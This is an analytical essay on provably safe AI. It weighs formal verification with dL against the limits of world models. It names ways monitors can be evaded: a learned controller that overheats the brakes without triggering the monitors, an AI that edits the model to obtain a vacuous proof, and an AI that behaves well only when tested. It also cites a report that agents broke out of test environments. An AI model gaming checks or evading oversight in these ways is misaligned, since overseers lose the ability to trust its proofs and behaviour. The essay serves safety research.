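Engineers know from mechanics that a car's stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the road, so their model can leave out nearly everything else. No comparable theory exists for an AI agent that sends messages and runs code on the internet. A proof that the agent's network traffic never crashes someone else's server would need a world model that includes that server and any faults its owner has not found yet.

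It is also difficult to model people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the set of things each person might do, without probabilities, and making the verifier cover the whole set. The highway model treats the other car this way, and it works because that car cannot brake harder than Bmax or drive faster than V, so our car always has a safe response. Nobody knows a similar limit on what people might do after reading a message from an AI. If the set includes every possible reaction, no message is provably safe, because some reader might respond to any message by hurting someone. Excluding some reactions means that the proof does not cover readers who react in those ways.

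The specification is also harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so a precise specification would need a very detailed world model. A measurable substitute can fail once an AI optimises for it. If the specification limits the number of complaints, for instance, an AI can satisfy it by making complaints harder to file.

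### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a stronger programme. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a given specification. Secure devices would also check for compliance before sensitive physical actions. In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to create a virus. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce anything without a proof that it is safe for humans, DNA synthesis machines would not run without such a proof, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not fly.

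AI would write the code and the proofs, and people would remain responsible for the specifications. To trust the result, a person would have to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. KeYmaera X divides the work similarly, with a small core that checks every proof step regardless of how it was found.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proofs can guarantee control over an AI far more intelligent than people. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

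The argument works for a fully specified digital machine, where a proof could in principle check every state, although there may be far too many. It fails for physical systems because a "model" in Gödel's theorem is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, whether or not it resembles the real world. If an engineer assumes only that the braking deceleration B is greater than 0, no proof can show that a car stops within 50 m from 20 m/s, because brakes that deliver 1 m/s² also satisfy the assumption. A real car with brakes that deliver 5 m/s² still stops in 40 m, so the missing proof doesn't help an adversary unless she can weaken the brakes.

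Tegmark and Omohundro add that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. For a physical system, what is provably impossible also depends on the model. According to the braking-car theorem, the car cannot pass the obstacle, but on ice it hits the obstacle at 17.6 m/s.

They list provable hardware and provable sensors among the unsolved problems. For hardware, they say a key challenge is bounding the error between a physical device and the computation that approximates it, which is again the problem of model compliance.

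### Has the problem only moved?

Doubts about provably safe AI are older than these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might lose relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

Critics of the recent proposals point to more immediate gaps. Biology has no complete set of rules from which a prover could derive what a new molecule does to a human body. Even with complete rules, the prover would need detailed data about the state of that body, which nobody can collect. Strong guarantees are therefore unattainable for the threats that matter most, which nearly always involve people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose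 to infer such facts from data and allow for uncertainty, which makes the guarantee depend on the quality of the data.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that looks for bugs by generating random test cases. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the safety problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. He would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong. He says that checking DNA for safety as Tegmark and Omohundro propose would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also considers the weights of large neural networks far beyond what verification tools can handle.

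Experience with dL supports his main point. The proof about the braking car replaced the question "Will it crash?" with eleven assumptions about brakes, sensors, timing and the road. This is useful for a car because someone is responsible for each assumption and can test it. Nobody can test a world model of human society in the same way, so checking that model may be as hard as answering the original question of whether the AI is safe.

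His objection about weights applies only to plans to verify the AI itself. Such plans face a severe problem of scale, since NCubeV took 3.6 hours to search a driving network with only 512 neurons. In online replies to critics in 2024, Omohundro agrees that trying to bound the behaviour of large networks may not be fruitful. He would instead require the AI to produce a program or plan with a proof of that program or plan's safety. VeriPhy also leaves its controller unverified, but it checks each action itself instead of requiring a proof from the controller.

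#### Replies to the charge of complexity

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They point out that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a car with ten control cycles a second, an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 96.5% probability of safety over an hour's drive. Guaranteeing 99.9% requires an ε below about one in 36 million. Engineers can use the formula to calculate how accurate the model must be, but they need evidence from outside the proof to establish the value of ε.

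They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because a planner's model only has to be right about the chosen plan, while the model in a safety proof must include every dangerous run. For example, a commuter can reliably plan a route across a city without being able to list everything that might go wrong on the way. In dL terms, planning is closer to proving a diamond formula, which needs only one good run, whereas a safety proof establishes a box formula, which requires every run to be safe.

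Finally, they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The braking car example largely supports this, although no formula includes the definition of d.

### Known physics and layered models

Omohundro answers the claim that physics lacks complete rules by arguing that current theory covers everything in everyday experience. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who says the theory is well tested up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. Omohundro adds that a proof does not have to simulate every movement. For example, the total energy of a mass on an ideal spring never changes, and this alone limits how far and how fast the mass can move.

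Proofs in dL often work like this. The argument about brakes that pulse and fade tracks the car's spare room without calculating its path. But none of the failures in the earlier examples involved unknown physics. They came from wet brakes, a late control cycle, a distance sensor 1.5 m behind the bumper and a "slower" command that made the car accelerate. An engineer cannot learn from particle physics how worn a particular brake pad is. Even the spring's energy stays constant only if nobody pushes the mass.

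Omohundro also points out that engineers already work with layers of models, each justified by the layer below. A chip designer can reason about ones and zeros because circuit design rules ensure that voltages behave like ones and zeros.

Here too dL has suitable tools, including refinement proofs, component contracts and VeriPhy's chain of proofs. But the bottom layer depends on measurements, such as the bench tests of the car brake. Omohundro acknowledges that engineering models combine physics with experiments, and says that experiments alone can support probabilistic guarantees, provided later conditions match those of the tests.

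Omohundro's own example of a failed layer is an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. This can expose secret keys. The digital model of the chip does not include these flips, so proofs in that model do not rule out the attack. Omohundro proposes modelling the electrical effect formally and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never use a dangerous access pattern. This would be a sound repair, like adding wet brakes to the car's model, but nobody can make it until someone discovers the effect.

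### Limits from complexity and information theory

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that approaches based on specifying correct behaviour face limits in principle. One result concerns an AI checking whether it has understood its instructions. Young represents ambiguous words as variables with two possible meanings, and the instructions as constraints on how those meanings combine. Deciding whether any consistent interpretation exists is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method that worked in every case would also yield one for many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method.

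This is a limit on the worst case, and dL users already work with a harder one, since quantifier elimination can take doubly exponential time. Even so, KeYmaera X checks each of the two highway proofs in under a minute. Guaranteed safe AI also does not require an AI to verify its own understanding. A separate program checks the finished proof, which is much easier than finding it. The result is more relevant to rules in ordinary language that an AI has to interpret for itself.

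Young's other result compares a specification I with the truth about harm, O. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether an action is harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young concludes that for an ambiguous concept such as harm,

I(O; I) < H(O)

so no specification captures the concept completely.

I(O; I) is defined as H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains when we know the specification's verdict, so the inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. It is plausible that no specification of harm settles every case, but Young's theorem assumes this, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

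An incomplete specification can still be safe. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit, and compare two rules:

| Rule | Information about harm | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time in both cases | 0.53 bits | 10% | 10% |
| Cautious | 0.31 bits | None | 50% |

Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio of I(O; I) to H(O), but here the more dangerous rule scores higher. Dalrymple and colleagues include cautious rules, such as the braking car's guard, among the possible specifications. The guard forbids some safe actions, such as coasting at 42.5 m, and permits no unsafe ones in the model. For broad concepts such as harm, it is hard to find a cautious rule that still permits useful work.

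### When something searches for the gap

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this without a complete model of the world. But an attacker, or a capable AI that gains something by getting around a limit, can search for a system's weakest point, unlike the wind and traffic that act on a bridge.

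Margins based on ordinary data are less reliable against such a search. The Gaussian distance sensor described earlier overstates the distance by more than 0.5 m about once in 97 hours. If the car is close enough to an obstacle for this to matter in one cycle out of 1,000, and the two events are independent, they coincide about once in 97,000 hours. But an attacker who can manipulate the sensor can choose a moment when the car is close and push every reading in the same direction, so that the car loses more room in each cycle. Recordings of ordinary driving contain no such attacks, so they can't show how large the margin should be.

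A backup component can fail for the same reason as the component it backs up. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, together they miss one in a million. But someone who designs an object to fool both sensors can make both miss it every time.

The controller itself may also be the adversary. A dL proof still holds in that case as long as the machine complies with the model, because `a := *` already covers the worst possible choice in every cycle. The danger comes from permitted actions whose effects the model leaves out.

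Suppose a controller alternates between accelerating and braking at 3 m/s² on an empty road until the brakes are so hot that they can deliver at most 4 m/s² instead of 5. The controller monitor accepts every action, and the model monitor detects no deviation because a command for 3 m/s² still produces 3 m/s². The car then approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, and the controller accelerates for one last cycle from 42.814 m away, the shortest distance at which the guard permits acceleration. The controller monitor forces full braking in the next cycle, but the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

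A human driver would rarely do all this by accident. A learning system with a reward for causing collisions could find the sequence by trial and error in a simulator that models brake temperature. Engineers can add temperature to the verified model, or limit how much heat the brakes absorb, but only if they think of it. The search also makes the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ unreliable if engineers estimated ε from ordinary driving, because the controller can learn to reach the states in which the model is wrong.

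*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reports that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

Omohundro accepts that every security proof holds only against a stated class of attackers. In his example of a steel structure, if someone tampers with the manufacture of the beams, the engineer's formulas for steel no longer apply. He concludes that formal models must also include the ways an adversary could break their assumptions. For the braking car, an assessor can start by asking who could deliberately make each assumption false, and how.

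An attacker can also exploit the response to an alarm. Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices that detect tampering through sensors for temperature, pressure, electromagnetic fields and other signals, then erase their secret keys. They acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger the erasure to disable a device. Similarly, if a car brakes fully at every alarm, anyone who can disturb its sensors can stop it in a motorway lane.

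### Limits that proofs can enforce

Proofs are more promising when the harm to prevent has a short physical description and few causes. Young proposes limits on an AI's speed, force and reach that work independently of its software, as a circuit breaker does when it cuts off excessive current. Suppose a hardware limiter keeps a robot arm below 0.25 m/s, and the arm and its load weigh at most 10 kg together. The kinetic energy then stays below about 0.31 J, whatever plan the AI follows. This bound assumes that the limiter works and that the mass stays within 10 kg, and technicians can test both assumptions. The limit does not prevent harm that the arm can do slowly, such as pressing the wrong button on a control panel.

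Whether a safety proof for DNA synthesis needs a model of biology depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To prove this, engineers need a list of forbidden sequences, a correct comparison program and hardware that obeys it, but no model of the human body. The proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. They also propose an AI agent that verifies for any sequence that the risk of harmful applications is below a given limit. This requires a model of how molecules cause disease, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection fully applies.

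Proofs can also let engineers use a controller that nobody trusts. They could replace the untrusted controller in VeriPhy's sandbox with a far more capable AI without changing the proof, but the AI must not be able to alter the sandbox's memory, delay its cycles or act through another channel. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a program that only chooses a speed, but much harder for an agent that can write and run code on the same network.

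### When proofs become cheap

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, which a proof checker can review but no person could.

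Similar work covers hardware and low-level software. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic uses an AI agent to verify software and hardware. The company SF-Tensor is formalising a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics chips to prove programs for them correct. Hatfield-Dodds warns that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to networks that compute with rounded ones. Precise models of the chips' arithmetic could help to solve this problem.

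AI could also help dL users by finding loop invariants and doing the other manual proof work. Engineers could then widen a model and redo its proof whenever a test revealed a new delay or a weaker brake. They would also have time to make a separate model for each road surface.

An AI asked to finish a proof may take shortcuts. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI must prove correctness for all cases. This is true once someone has fixed the statement to prove. If the AI may also edit the model, it can add d ≥ 0 to the evolution domain and obtain a vacuous proof that the checker accepts. People should therefore control the model and the specification, and repeat the checks with broken controllers after every change. Proofs also cannot establish how well the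 brakes work on a wet road.

#### How a funder changed course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Its larger aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

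In November 2025, Dalrymple said ARIA had stopped a planned project to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the project's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and made cybersecurity the main application.

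Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She chose cybersecurity partly because formal verification has a track record there. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That result is evidence about software security, but it does not show that anyone had proved the helicopter would fly safely.

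Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must be able to audit them. She also lists as an open problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about this system and not another. Every buyer of a verified car will face this problem.

ARIA now accepts proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs that rest on clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team attacks each verified system to find behaviour that the model leaves out, which is also the purpose of conformance testing for a car. Control systems for energy, transport and medical devices remain a later goal. Ammann describes one possible design, in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller are certified together. Fulton, Platzer, Bohrer and their colleagues have already built small versions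 of the monitored part with dL. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Clean miles and theorems

A record of safe driving covers things that no one modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. With 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. To show with the same confidence that a car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one.

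This limit covers crashes caused by worn brakes, faulty sensors and mistakes that no engineer anticipated. It depends on later driving resembling the test driving. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them.

An excellent average can hide poor performance in rare situations. If one mile in 100,000 contains an unusual road closure, the fleet meets about 3,000 of them in 300 million miles. Even if it handles every one correctly, we can conclude only that it fails at no more than about one closure in 1,000. A theorem covers a rare state as fully as a common one, provided the state is in the model. Likewise, the formal search of the first highway network found faults that 1,000 random runs had missed.

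Past performance has a further weakness as evidence about advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI, unlike a brake pad, might recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. They also expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so a long record of good behaviour may come from conditions that no longer exist.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of evidence by using operating data to test the theorem's assumptions as well as to count crashes. Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet needs hundreds of millions of miles to estimate their rate, but every hard stop provides a measurement of the braking deceleration B, and every control cycle provides one of the cycle time T. A thousand hard stops can reveal that the brakes are weaker than assumed, long before the fleet has driven far enough for crash data to show it.
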